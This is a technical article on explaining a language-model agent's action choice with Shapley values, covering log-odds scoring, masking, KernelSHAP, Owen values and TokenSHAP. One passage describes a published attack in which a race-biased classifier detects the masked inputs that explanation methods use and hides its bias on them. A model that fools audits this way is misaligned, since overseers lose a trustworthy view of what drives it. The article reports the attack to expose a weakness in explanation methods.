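# Shapley values over input words as explanations of a language model's choice among actions

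## Language models that choose actions, and the Shapley value

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Developers also use these models to choose actions. A program gives the model a description of a situation and a list of permitted actions, then carries out the action the model chooses. The model and the program together make up an agent. Shapley-value attribution is a way to explain one of these choices after the fact. It assigns each word of the text a positive or negative number that represents the word's share of the credit for the choice. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule for calculating these shares in 1953. It comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how people who earn something jointly might divide it.

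Suppose an agent monitors an office building by reading short reports and choosing one of two actions, "evacuate" or "wait". Given the report "Smoke seen in the stairwell and spreading.", it chooses "evacuate". The person responsible for the building will want to know which words influenced that choice, and by how much. "Smoke" and "spreading" are obvious candidates, but "stairwell" could also have influenced it, and the agent's one-word answer doesn't show which words did.

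### From the report to a score

Language models process text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Mindful Modeler's newsletter post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which is split into eight tokens, including "Kr" and "usty". The model uses these tokens to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 200,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5. In the example, the most likely next token is "No", at about 36%. A language model can therefore be seen as a classifier with a very large number of classes, and methods for explaining classifiers also apply to it.

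The building agent needs only two of those classes. Its prompt (the whole text that the model receives, instructions included) ends with a request to answer in a single letter, E for "evacuate" or W for "wait", so that each action corresponds to one token. Suppose the model gives E a probability of 0.68 and W a probability of 0.25, and spreads the remaining 0.07 over tokens that name neither action. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, faced the same situation with models that had to choose between two flights or two hotels. The recipe there is to rescale the two probabilities so that they sum to one, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27, and to take the logarithm of their ratio:

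$$f(x) = \log \frac{p(\text{evacuate};\, x)}{p(\text{wait};\, x)}$$

This quantity is the log-odds of evacuating over waiting, where $x$ is the prompt. It is the prompt's *score*, the number to divide among the words. The smoke report has a score of 1.0. A score of zero means the two actions are equally likely, and a negative score means waiting is more likely. Each one-unit increase multiplies the odds of evacuating by about 2.7.

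Mohammadi gives two reasons for dividing the log-odds rather than the probability. Contributions add on the log-odds scale, and the probability scale compresses answers near zero and one. Suppose the log-odds of evacuating start at 0 and two words each add 2, whatever else the prompt contains. Adding one word raises the probability of evacuating from 0.50 to 0.88, and adding the other then raises it from 0.88 to 0.98. Whichever word is added second has a smaller effect on the probability, even though both words have the same effect on the log-odds in either order.

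### Changing one word at a time

The simplest way to test a word's effect is to remove it and see how the score changes. Terms from game theory help describe precisely what this test measures. A *player* is a piece of the prompt that can receive credit, here a word. A *coalition* is a set of players present in the prompt while all the others are absent. The *reference* is the prompt with every player absent, and credit is measured relative to its score. There is more than one way to make a word absent, and the choice affects the results. For now, an underscore replaces each absent word.

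In this example, only "smoke" and "spreading" are players, and the rest of the prompt stays fixed. The scores below are illustrative. The value $v(S)$ of a coalition $S$ is the score of its prompt minus the score of the reference.

| Players present | Score | Probability of "evacuate" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| "smoke" | −1 | 0.27 | 1 |
| "spreading" | −2 | 0.12 | 0 |
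| both | 1 | 0.73 | 3 |

Together the two words raise the score by 3. A player's *alone effect* is the change in the score when it is the only player added to the reference, which is 1 for "smoke" and 0 for "spreading". A player's *left-out effect* is the drop in the score when only that player is removed from the complete prompt, which is 3 for "smoke" and 2 for "spreading". The alone effects add up to 1 and the left-out effects to 5, so neither set divides the 3 units exactly. This is because the words have an *interaction*, which is their joint effect minus the sum of their alone effects, here 3 − 1 − 0 = 2. That is roughly what one would expect, since "spreading" means little until the report mentions something that spreads.

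Some models avoid this problem because, unlike a language model, they have a formula that separates the inputs' contributions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, start from naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats its inputs as independent once the class is known. Its logarithm is a sum with one term per input, so we can read each input's contribution directly. In their example, the base rate of survival on the Titanic is 32%, and the model predicts 67% for one passenger. Being female accounts for the rise, while travelling third class and being an adult both lower the prediction.

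When inputs interact, their left-out effects can add up to too much or too little. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a group that earns 1 if every member takes part and nothing otherwise. Losing any one member loses the whole 1, so the group can't give every member the amount it would lose without them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the opposite case, in which someone who knows logic is asked for the result of "1 OR 1". The answer is still 1 if either value is hidden, so each value seems irrelevant when tested alone. The same could happen with a report to the building agent that mentions both smoke and flames. The agent might still evacuate if either word were removed, but wait if both were. Testing one word at a time would then suggest that neither mattered.

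### The average over all orders

Shapley's solution adds the players one at a time and credits each with the change in value it brings. When player $i$ joins a coalition $S$, this change is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the player's *marginal contribution* to $S$. It depends on who joined earlier, so the rule averages it over every possible order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the result as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random.

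Two words can arrive in two orders. If "smoke" comes first it adds 1, and "spreading" then adds 2. If "spreading" comes first it adds 0, and "smoke" then adds 3. The averages are (1 + 3)/2 = 2 for "smoke" and (2 + 0)/2 = 1 for "spreading", and these are their Shapley values. They add up to 3. For $n$ players the formula is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\omega} \left[ v(S_i(\omega) \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i(\omega)) \right]$$

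where the sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\omega$, and $S_i(\omega)$ is the set of players who arrive before $i$ in order $\omega$.

Many orders lead through the same coalition, so one can also sum over coalitions and count how many orders each stands for:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N,\; i \notin S} q_S \,\big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big), \qquad q_S = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

Here $N$ is the set of all players, $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$, and the weight $q_S$ is the share of all orders in which exactly the players in $S$ come before $i$. The players in $S$ can come before $i$ in $|S|!$ orders, and the remaining players can come after it in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders. If all seven words of the smoke report are players, there are 5,040 orders but only 128 coalitions. Only "seen" and "the" come before "smoke" in 2! × 4! = 48 of those orders, so the coalition of those two words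 gets a weight of 48/5,040.

Coalitions of each size receive the same total weight, $1/n$, so a player's alone effect and left-out effect each have a weight of $1/n$ in its Shapley value. With two players, the Shapley value is the average of the two effects. With seven players, the two effects together have 2/7 of the weight, and with the 49 players in Mohammadi's flight question, they have about 4%. The rest of the weight goes to prompts with some of the words blanked out, which nobody wrote or sent. A word's Shapley value can therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if an editor struck that word from the actual report, so Mohammadi also reports the alone effect and the left-out effect. When players do not interact, all three numbers are equal.

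Štrumbelj and Kononenko derive the same value differently. They split the total into the separate effect of each input and the interaction of each group of inputs, then divide each interaction equally among the members of its group. In the smoke example, each word keeps its separate effect and gets half of the 2 units of interaction, which gives 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 1 = 1 as before. In the "1 OR 1" puzzle, the chance that the result is 1 is 3/4 when both values are hidden. Knowing either value alone raises it by 1/4, and knowing both also raises it by 1/4, so the interaction is 1/4 − (1/4 + 1/4) = −1/4. Each value therefore gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, so neither looks irrelevant.

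Štrumbelj and Kononenko justify dividing an interaction equally among its members by arguing that it would not exist without every one of them. One might reply that "smoke" changes the score on its own and "spreading" does not, so "smoke" should also get more of their joint effect. The case for the equal split is an argument from axioms.

### Four properties, one rule

In their textbook chapter *The Shapley value*, Maschler, Solan and Zamir characterise the value as the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null player property and additivity.

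Efficiency means that the players' values add up to the value of the full coalition. For the report, the words' credits sum to the score of the complete prompt minus the score of the reference, 1 − (−2) = 3. *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same property with a model that rates the sentiment of "Sorry! I wish that went better". The model's average output is 0.5 and its output for this sentence is 0.29, so the words' contributions sum to −0.21. If the building agent favors waiting when neither player is in the prompt, the reference score includes that preference, and no word gets credit for it.

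Symmetry requires that two words receive equal credit if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither. If "smoke" and "flames" were interchangeable for the model, they would receive equal credit, whichever came first in the report.

A null player is a word that never changes the score, whatever other words are present, and its credit is zero. A word that does change the score can also get zero credit, because it may shift the score toward evacuating in some coalitions and toward waiting in others, and these effects can cancel. Zero credit therefore does not prove that the model ignored the word. A word that has no effect alone is not necessarily a null player either. "Spreading" does not change the score by itself, but it adds 2 when "smoke" is present.

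Under additivity, if each coalition's value in one game is the sum of its values in two other games with the same players, then each player's credit in that game is the sum of its credits in the other two. The effects of words within one game need not add up; the smoke example has all four properties and an interaction of 2. The log-odds score is the log probability of "evacuate" minus the log probability of "wait", so by additivity a word's credit for the log-odds is its credit for the first minus its credit for the second. We can compare these two credits to check whether "smoke" mainly made evacuating more likely or mainly made waiting less likely.

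Only one rule has all four properties, which can be shown by splitting a game into pieces. Any game is a sum of pieces, one for each group of players. Each piece has a fixed value (possibly negative) when the whole group is present and zero otherwise. The smoke game is the sum of a piece worth 1 for "smoke" and a piece worth 2 for the pair. Within a piece, players outside the group are null and get nothing. The members are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal amounts, and efficiency makes those amounts add up to the piece's value. By additivity, a player's amount in the whole game is the sum of its amounts in the pieces.

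The equal split therefore follows, mainly because of additivity. "Smoke" and "spreading" are interchangeable in the second piece but not in the whole game, and additivity requires us to divide the piece without looking at the whole game. It is coherent to think that "smoke" should get more of the joint effect because it also works alone, but anyone who thinks so has to give up additivity. Jackson and colleagues point out that other axioms lead to other divisions.

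### From games to SHAP

Shapley's 1953 paper was about people who play games for a payoff. Sobolev's encyclopedia entry, *Shapley value*, lists three axioms for the value, because Shapley worded efficiency so that it also covered null players. The early applications were economic; one of Shapley's own concerns how a landlord and the peasants who work the landlord's field might share the crop. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to single predictions of a classifier in 2010, with the input features as players, and published a further paper on such contributions in 2014. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended their method to include a range of others. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced the version that most practitioners know, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), as a framework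 with accompanying software. It showed that six existing explanation methods share one form, a baseline plus one number per feature. Mosca and colleagues counted some 6,900 papers citing it by May 2022.

Lundberg and Lee also proved a uniqueness theorem, adapted from a 1985 result by H. Peyton Young. Among all explanations of that additive form, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output, a feature missing from the input must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition. They state that the result holds for a given way of representing absent features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates the theorem and likewise takes the value of every coalition as fixed beforehand, leaving open how to fix it. For SHAP, Lundberg and Lee chose the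 model's expected output given only the features present. The smoke example used an underscore for absent words. Another placeholder would change the numbers in the table and the Shapley value of "smoke", and the new values would still have all four properties.

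## How Shapley values are computed for the words of a prompt

An analyst first has to decide which pieces of the prompt count as players, what replaces an absent player (the underscore in the smoke example), and which number to read from the model. The analyst then gets that number for many coalitions of players and averages the changes that come from adding each player.

### Players and placeholders

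Besides the report, the building agent's prompt contains an instruction, a list of the two actions and the request for a single letter. If those words were also players, many coalitions would lack the question, and nothing would prompt the model to answer E or W. It makes sense to keep them fixed and use as players only the words whose influence is in doubt.

Tokens are the smallest possible players, but a fragment like "Kr" means little to a person. Larger pieces are easier to interpret and leave fewer coalitions to score. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) asked a model to diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms and treated each symptom as one player.

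The text masker in SHAP, the component that hides words, replaces an absent player with a placeholder. By default, this is the mask token of the model's own tokenizer, or "…" if there is none. Models of the BERT family have a mask token because they are trained to fill in hidden words, but most models that generate text don't have one. The masker can also replace a whole run of absent tokens with a single placeholder, which shortens the prompt.

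The length of a text can affect its reference score, the model's output when every word is masked. A notebook in SHAP's older documentation applies SHAP to a model that rates film reviews, replacing each absent token with one mask token. With every word masked, three reviews scored −2.17, −0.72 and −2.18, although they then differed only in length. The model tended to rate longer reviews as more positive.

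Deleting a word avoids odd symbols but can produce a new message. Deleting "Nobody" from "Nobody saw flames" leaves "saw flames", which reads like a report of a fire, while "_ saw flames" at least shows that something is missing. Replacing the word with a random one keeps the length, but the random word has its own meaning, so the analyst has to try several and average the scores.

A second language model could also fill the gaps with plausible words. The prompts would then read like normal text, but the model may restore the words the analyst removed, as it likely would by guessing "smoke" for "_ seen in the stairwell and spreading". Filling the gaps this way comes closer to the expected output that Lundberg and Lee chose for SHAP. SHAP's text masker returns only one masked version of the prompt for each coalition, so it does not average over different replacements.

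### Masked prompts as unfamiliar text

Seven players give 128 prompts, and all but one have gaps. An agent that handles ordinary reports sensibly could respond erratically to "_ seen _ _ _ and _". *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) objects to explanations that rest on such inputs, because the random seed of the training run and the model's prior (the answer it leans toward before any evidence) then influence the importance of a feature. Two copies of the building agent, trained from different seeds, might agree on every report that anyone would write but have different Shapley values because they disagree on reports full of underscores.

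Someone can hide a model's bias by making the model behave differently on the artificial inputs that explanation methods generate. *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Fulop, 2024) repeated an attack of this kind that Slack and colleagues had published in 2020. The model based its predictions about defendants in Broward County, Florida, entirely on race, but an added component detected artificial inputs and concealed the bias on them. KernelSHAP, the best-known sampling method in the SHAP software, then gave larger values to several other features than to race. SHAP's partition method, which tries fewer combinations of features, still exposed the dependence on race, though it also gave large values to irrelevant features. The experiment shows that a model's behavior on masked inputs can be a poor guide to its behavior on real ones, but it tested only one type of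 attack, on tables of data rather than text, and Fulop does not claim that the partition method would withstand others.

One reply to the objection is to train the model on inputs with missing features as well as complete ones, so that masked prompts resemble its training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* proposes this method, called Counterfactual Training, and recommends some replacements for missing features over others. It does not guarantee that this removes the influence of the seed and the prior. Someone who buys access to a finished model also cannot retrain it, and an explanation of a retrained model may not hold for the model that made the original choice.

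A more modest reply is that a Shapley value describes how the model behaves on a stated set of prompts, including those with missing words. That is true by definition, but the person responsible for the building asked about the complete report. In practice, the analyst can repeat the calculation with two or three ways of removing words. If "smoke" gets a value of about 2 whether the removed words are replaced with underscores, deleted or replaced with random words, the value is probably not due to one particular method. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a prompt missing most of its words is strange whichever method is used.

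### Log-odds, probability or the action itself

The smoke example used log-odds. Software differs on this point: the film-review notebook scores log-odds, while the toolkit ferret passes probabilities to SHAP. An analyst who cares only about what the agent does could use a score of 1 if it picks "evacuate" and 0 if it picks "wait". In the smoke example the agent evacuates only when both words are present. The three scores give these credits:

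| Score | Credit of "smoke" | Credit of "spreading" | Share of "smoke" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of evacuating over waiting | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Probability of "evacuate" | 0.38 | 0.23 | 62% |
| 1 for "evacuate", 0 for "wait" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

With the 1-or-0 score, "smoke" loses its lead because it gets no credit for raising the probability of evacuating from 0.12 to 0.27 by itself. The agent still waits, so the score stays at 0. This score is suited to finding which words changed the decision. It is useless when the agent would evacuate whatever words were missing, because every word then gets zero credit, even if some made the agent far more confident.

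Log-odds have the opposite weakness. A word that raises the probability of evacuating from 0.98 to 0.9999 adds 5.3 to the log-odds. A word that raises it from 0.30 to 0.95 adds only 3.8, even though it changes the model's choice from "wait" to "evacuate" and the first word doesn't change the choice.

Credits for probabilities are also subject to a constraint. Whatever words are present, the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one. If we add up the games for all the answers, we get a game in which every coalition has the same score. No word changes that score, so each word's credit in the combined game is zero, and by additivity

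$$\sum_a \phi_i(p_a) = 0,$$

where $\phi_i(p_a)$ is word $i$'s credit for the probability of answer $a$. "Smoke" has a credit of 0.38 for "evacuate", so its credit for "wait" must be −0.38. With ten actions, a word that earns credit for one action must lose the same amount over the other nine, even if it has nothing to do with most of them.

Log-probabilities don't have this constraint, and they are convenient when there are more than two actions. Suppose the building agent could also call the fire service, and "smoke" has credits of 1.2 for the log-probability of "evacuate", −0.8 for "wait" and 1.5 for "call". Its credit for evacuating rather than waiting is 1.2 − (−0.8) = 2.0, and its credit for evacuating rather than calling is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3. So "smoke" counted in favor of evacuating over waiting but slightly against evacuating over calling. The credit for "evacuate" alone doesn't show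 this difference. Subtracting also cancels the effect of anything in the prompt that raises the log-probabilities of both actions equally.

When an action's name takes several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens in place. A word's credit for the name is likewise the sum of its credits for the tokens. SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* shows how much a word's credit can vary between output tokens. It fixes the input "I know many people who are Russian." and the output "They love their vodka!", and scores each output token separately. The score for "vodka" is −9.30 with all input words masked and −6.92 with all present. "Russian" has a credit of 2.65 for "vodka" but −0.49 for "They". When "Greek" replaces "Russian" in the input, "Greek" has a credit of 0.16 for "vodka".

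### Scoring every coalition, or a sample

With seven words, the analyst can score all 128 coalitions and apply the formula directly. Naudot and colleagues point out that a program should store each score. A program that goes word by word and queries the model each time a coalition comes up makes $n \cdot 2^n$ calls, or 896 for the smoke report, instead of $2^n$. Storage does not help much with longer texts, because the 49 players in Mohammadi's flight question form about 563 trillion coalitions.

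The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to sample some of the possible word orders instead of using all of them. A program shuffles the words many times, restores them one by one in each shuffled order, and averages the changes in score for each word. In any order, the changes add up to the full score minus the reference score, so the estimates always have the right total. For 49 players, 100 orders take 4,802 model calls, with 48 for the partial prompts in each order and 2 for the reference and the complete prompt, which all the orders share.

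The estimate for one word comes with a standard error,

$$\mathrm{SE}_i = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of sampled orders and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of word $i$'s changes across them. In the smoke example, "smoke" adds 1 or 3 with equal chance, so the standard deviation is 1. The standard error is 0.1 with 100 orders, and it takes 400 orders to halve it.

The standard error can be misleadingly small when a word affects the score only alongside a rare combination of other words. Suppose one of 49 words changes the score only if the other 48 are already present. It has an effect only when it comes last in an order, and there is about a 13% chance that it never comes last in 100 random orders. Its estimated credit and standard error would then both be zero.

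### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP obtains the same values by fitting a linear model rather than by averaging over orders. It approximates the score of every coalition with a sum in which each word present adds a fixed amount. Because words interact, usually no such sum fits all the coalitions exactly, so the method finds the amounts that fit best, weighting errors on some coalitions more heavily than on others.

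The program first draws a sample of coalitions and scores their prompts. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) sets out the data as a table with one row per coalition and one column per word, with 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The program then finds the amounts $\phi_i$ that minimize

$$\sum_{S} w(S)\Big(f(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

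where $f(S)$ is the score of the prompt in which only the words in $S$ are present. For seven words, a coalition of one or six words has a weight of 1/7, a coalition of two or five has 1/35, and a coalition of three or four has 1/70. Very small and very large coalitions count most because they come closest to showing the effect of a single word.

The weight formula divides by zero for the reference and for the complete prompt. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the usual solution, which is to require an exact fit at both, so that $\phi_0$ equals the reference score and all the amounts add up to the complete prompt's score. Another option, from *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), is to give these two prompts a very large weight, such as a million.

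The smoke example is small enough to solve by hand. The reference score is −2, and the two amounts must add up to 3. "Smoke" by itself raises the score by 1 and "spreading" by 0, so amounts of 1 and 0 would fit perfectly, but they fall short of the required total by 2. Because the two one-word coalitions have equal weight, dividing the shortfall evenly gives the smallest squared error. The amounts are then 2 and 1, the same as the Shapley values found earlier.

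Lundberg and Lee proved that the fit over all coalitions always gives the Shapley values. This result depends on the weights, and *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that other weightings also give recognizable solutions. For example, weighting every coalition equally gives the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory. It averages a player's contribution over all coalitions instead of all orders, and its credits don't necessarily add up to the full coalition's value.

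Regression makes better use of each call to the model than sampling orders does, because every score helps to determine every word's credit. When orders are sampled, the score of a partial prompt affects only the credits of the word just added and the next one. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, regression was much more accurate on two decision trees, one that used ten features and one that used three out of 100. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* reports that KernelSHAP's estimates converge on the true values as the sample grows, and that in experiments they show no noticeable bias even with a modest number of coalitions.

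### Treating phrases as groups

For text, SHAP uses its partition method by default, which needs fewer model calls because it allows only some of the orders in which words can be added. It divides the text into phrases and the phrases into smaller phrases, down to single tokens. Words from the same phrase must be added one after another. The mathematician Guillermo Owen proposed this restriction in 1977 for players who belong to groups, and the resulting credits are called *Owen values*.

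The restriction can change the credits considerably. Suppose the building agent receives the report "Smoke spreading, thickening", and evacuates only if "smoke" is present together with at least one of the other two words. The score is 1 for "evacuate" and 0 for "wait", and the credit in each order goes to the word whose arrival changes the action:

| Order of arrival | Word that gets the credit |
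|---|---|
| smoke, spreading, thickening | "spreading" |
| smoke, thickening, spreading | "thickening" |
| spreading, smoke, thickening | "smoke" |
| thickening, smoke, spreading | "smoke" |
| spreading, thickening, smoke | "smoke" |
| thickening, spreading, smoke | "smoke" |

"Smoke" gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3, and the other two words have values of 1/6 each. If we treat "spreading, thickening" as a phrase, "smoke" can't come between its two words, which rules out the third and fourth orders in the table. "Smoke" gets the credit in two of the remaining four, so its Owen value is 1/2, and the other two words have values of 1/4 each.

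Fulop works through a game with the same numbers, in which two features of an image can substitute for each other, and finds the Owen values more faithful to how such a model works. According to the SHAP documentation, Owen values give a group the credit it would have had as a single player. This approach has some merit here, since the agent needs both "smoke" and the phrase, and each gets half. But the Shapley values better reflect that "smoke" is indispensable and neither of the other words is.

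The choice of phrases is harder to defend when it separates words that have the same effect on the agent, as "spreading" and "thickening" do here. A program that groups neighboring words could just as well put "smoke" with "spreading" and leave "thickening" by itself. "Thickening" then has to be added first or last. If it comes first, "smoke" is still missing, and if it comes last, the agent has already decided to evacuate. So "thickening" gets zero credit, while "spreading" gets 1/4 and "smoke" gets 3/4, even though only their positions in the sentence distinguish "spreading" from "thickening" for this agent.

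In SHAP's *_partition.py*, an older copy of the program, the method scores the reference and the complete text, then splits the text into two phrases and scores each alone. A phrase's credit is the average of the change it makes to the score when the other phrase is absent and when it is present. The program then splits each phrase in the same way, once with the other phrase absent and once with it present, and continues down the tree. It first splits the phrases whose presence changes the score most.

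The Chinese-language debugging notes *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记* follow the program through one example. A sentiment model rates the sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste." The recorded probabilities correspond to these log-odds of a positive rating:

| Words present | Log-odds of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | −0.69 |
| "What a great movie!" | 8.45 |
| "if you have no taste." | −3.03 |
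| all | 8.78 |

The first phrase raises the score by 9.14 by itself and by 11.81 when the second phrase is present. Its credit is the average of these changes, 10.47. The second phrase lowers the score by 2.34 by itself but raises it by 0.33 when the first is present, so its credit is about −1.00. A reader who saw only this negative credit would not guess that the phrase made the rating slightly more positive in the actual sentence.

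The program also stopped before it had split every phrase. It divided the second phrase's −1.00 equally among the six tokens, so "no", "taste" and the full stop each have a credit of −0.17. "Great" and "movie" each have 3.89 for the same reason, so their equal credits are no evidence that the model relied on "movie" as much as on "great". SHAP's text plot displays an unsplit phrase as a single block, but anyone who works with the list of numbers could miss that the phrase wasn't split.

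The older program stops after 500 evaluations by default. According to the documentation, the number of evaluations needed for a balanced tree grows with the square of the number of tokens. It is about $n(n-1)$ for $n$ tokens, according to a comment in the program, which exceeds 500 at 23 tokens. Lopsided trees need more, because the number of situations to test doubles with each level. Many agent prompts are far longer than 23 tokens, so an analyst who wants credits for single words has to raise the limit or use fewer players.

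The documentation calls these credits Owen values, but Fulop argues that nested groups give *Winter values*, a 1989 extension of Owen's rule to several levels of groups. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* also uses the label "binary winter values". With a single level of groups, the two rules give the same credits.

Another way to choose the groups is by grammar. *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demirtürk and colleagues) uses a constituency parse, which divides a sentence into nested grammatical phrases. SyntaxShap instead limits the coalitions with a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it modifies or completes. Its values satisfy symmetry, additivity and the null player property, but not efficiency. TextGenSHAP is a variant for long inputs.

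Naudot and colleagues also examine a shortcut that ignores phrases and moves a window along the text. It computes Shapley values for the words inside the window while keeping all the words outside present, then averages each word's values over the windows that contain it. With 49 players and a window of three, this takes at most 376 calls. In the example with "smoke", "spreading" and "thickening", a window of two gives credits of 1, 1/4 and 1/2. These add up to 1.75 instead of 1, and the two interchangeable words get different credits. The published proof that the shortcut violates efficiency and symmetry mistakenly leaves out the words outside the window when calculating the credits. Both properties still fail when those words are included, as the method requires.

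### When the model returns only text

Some providers don't reveal the probabilities behind a model's answers. If the agent samples its answers from those probabilities, the analyst can estimate them by sending each prompt many times and counting how often each action comes back. With 100 answers to a prompt, the standard error is about 0.04 if the true probability of "evacuate" is 0.73. Sending each prompt 100 times takes 12,800 calls for the seven-word report instead of 128. Log-odds are riskier to estimate this way because the estimate becomes infinite if one of the actions never comes back.

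*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) compares texts instead of counting actions. It deletes some of the tokens from a prompt and measures how similar the model's answer is to its answer to the complete prompt. The similarity is the cosine between the two answers' TF-IDF vectors, which are lists of word counts with less weight on common words. The cosine is high when the two lists have similar proportions. A token's credit is the average similarity over the coalitions that contain it, minus the average over those that do not.

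This score has drawbacks for explaining a choice among actions. If the answer is a single letter, the similarity is either 1 or 0, which is equivalent to scoring the action picked. If the answer is a sentence, it can share most of its words with one that calls for the opposite action, as with "Evacuate the building now" and "Do not evacuate the building now". A token's credit also measures only whether the token keeps the answer close to the original.

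The average in TokenSHAP also differs from a Shapley value. If the program scores every coalition, the difference between the average score with a token and the average score without it is the token's Banzhaf value. For "smoke" and two interchangeable words, the Banzhaf values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, while the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. TokenSHAP then rescales its credits, but they stay in the ratio 3 to 1 to 1 rather than 4 to 1 to 1. If the program scores only a sample of coalitions, the sample always includes those that lack exactly one token, so the effects of leaving out one token get extra weight. The printed procedure may use only these coalitions, because it takes a minimum where the description calls for a maximum and, as written, never draws random ones. The minimum is presumably a misprint.

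To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the original words received more credit than the inserted ones. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model named the important words, and 0.017 when the credits were random numbers. Random credits should show no difference on average, so a gap of 0.017 suggests that chance accounts for a good part of these figures, and Horovicz and Goldshmidt report no margin of error. A second experiment tested only the sampling, because it compared credits computed from samples of coalitions with credits computed from all coalitions by the same formula. They also claim better agreement with human judgment, but they describe no experiment with human judges.

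### When the answers are random

A model that samples its answers at random can give the same prompt two different scores. Naudot and colleagues work out how this affects the properties of the Shapley value. One property that can fail is efficiency, which requires the credits of all the words to add up to the right total. In that sum, each partial coalition's score is added in some places and subtracted in others, so it normally cancels out. If the program queries the model again each time it needs a score, the added and subtracted scores can differ, and the total may be wrong.

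Storing one score per coalition restores efficiency, because the plus and minus terms are then the same number and cancel. But each score still comes from a single random answer. Suppose the building agent evacuates with a probability of 0.73 whether or not either of two words is present. Both words should get a credit of zero, but with one stored answer for each of the four coalitions, a typical credit is about 0.44 in either direction, even though the credits still add up exactly. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers can make a model seem more predictable than it is.

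They also prove that symmetry and the null player property still hold when answers are random, but in a limited sense. A word gets zero credit if the program records exactly the same score with and without it every time. With random answers, a word can have no effect on the probabilities and still fail this condition, as both words do in the example. The practical remedy is to ask the model many times for each coalition and store the average. With 100 answers per coalition, the typical error in the example falls to about 0.04, and the credits still have the right total.

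Naudot and colleagues tested their variants on descriptions of patients with four to ten symptoms, using OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini at a temperature of 0.2, which makes its answers vary only a little. As before, each answer's score was its similarity to the original answer, but the comparison used numerical representations from a language model instead of word counts. They used the Shapley values computed with fresh answers as the standard. The version with stored answers stayed close to that standard for every number of symptoms, the left-out effects fluctuated most, and a window of three symptoms fell in between. The standard contains noise from the random answers, so a method could differ from it and still be just as close to the true values.

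## What can be proved about word scores and keyword rules

If the building agent decides by a keyword rule that we know, we can calculate each word's credit by hand and see how much of the rule we can recover from the credits. In the five rules below, the score without any keyword is −2, so the agent waits, and an increase of 4 is enough to make it evacuate. The keywords in each rule are the only players, and a placeholder replaces any that are absent.

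| Rule | Word | Shapley value | Alone effect | Left-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fire" adds 4 | "fire" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "fire" or "smoke" is enough to add 4 | "fire" | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| | "smoke" | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| "fire" and "nearby" together add 4 | "fire" | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| | "nearby" | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| "fire" adds 4 unless "no" is present | "fire" | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| | "no" | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| "alarm" adds 2 without "test" and subtracts 2 with it | "alarm" | 0 | 2 | −2 |
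| | "test" | −2 | 0 | −4 |

The first rule involves no interaction, so all three numbers are 4.

If either "fire" or "smoke" is enough to make the agent evacuate, the word added first contributes 4 and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 2. If the agent needs both "fire" and "nearby", only the word added second contributes 4, so each again averages 2. The credits are identical, but if one word is removed, the first agent still evacuates and the second waits. Someone who sees only the credits can't tell which rule the agent follows. The Banzhaf value doesn't help either, because with two players it equals the Shapley value.

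*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) relates this to the difference between necessary and sufficient causes. In an example that goes back to the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at certain temperatures and has either of two mutations. Lipton holds that the temperature is the better explanation, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues conclude that dividing the credit among all three causes conflicts with how people explain things. The division does favor the temperature, which gets 2/3 while each mutation gets 1/6, but one can't tell from these shares that the temperature is necessary. One can tell from the left-out effects, which are 1 for the temperature and 0 for each mutation.

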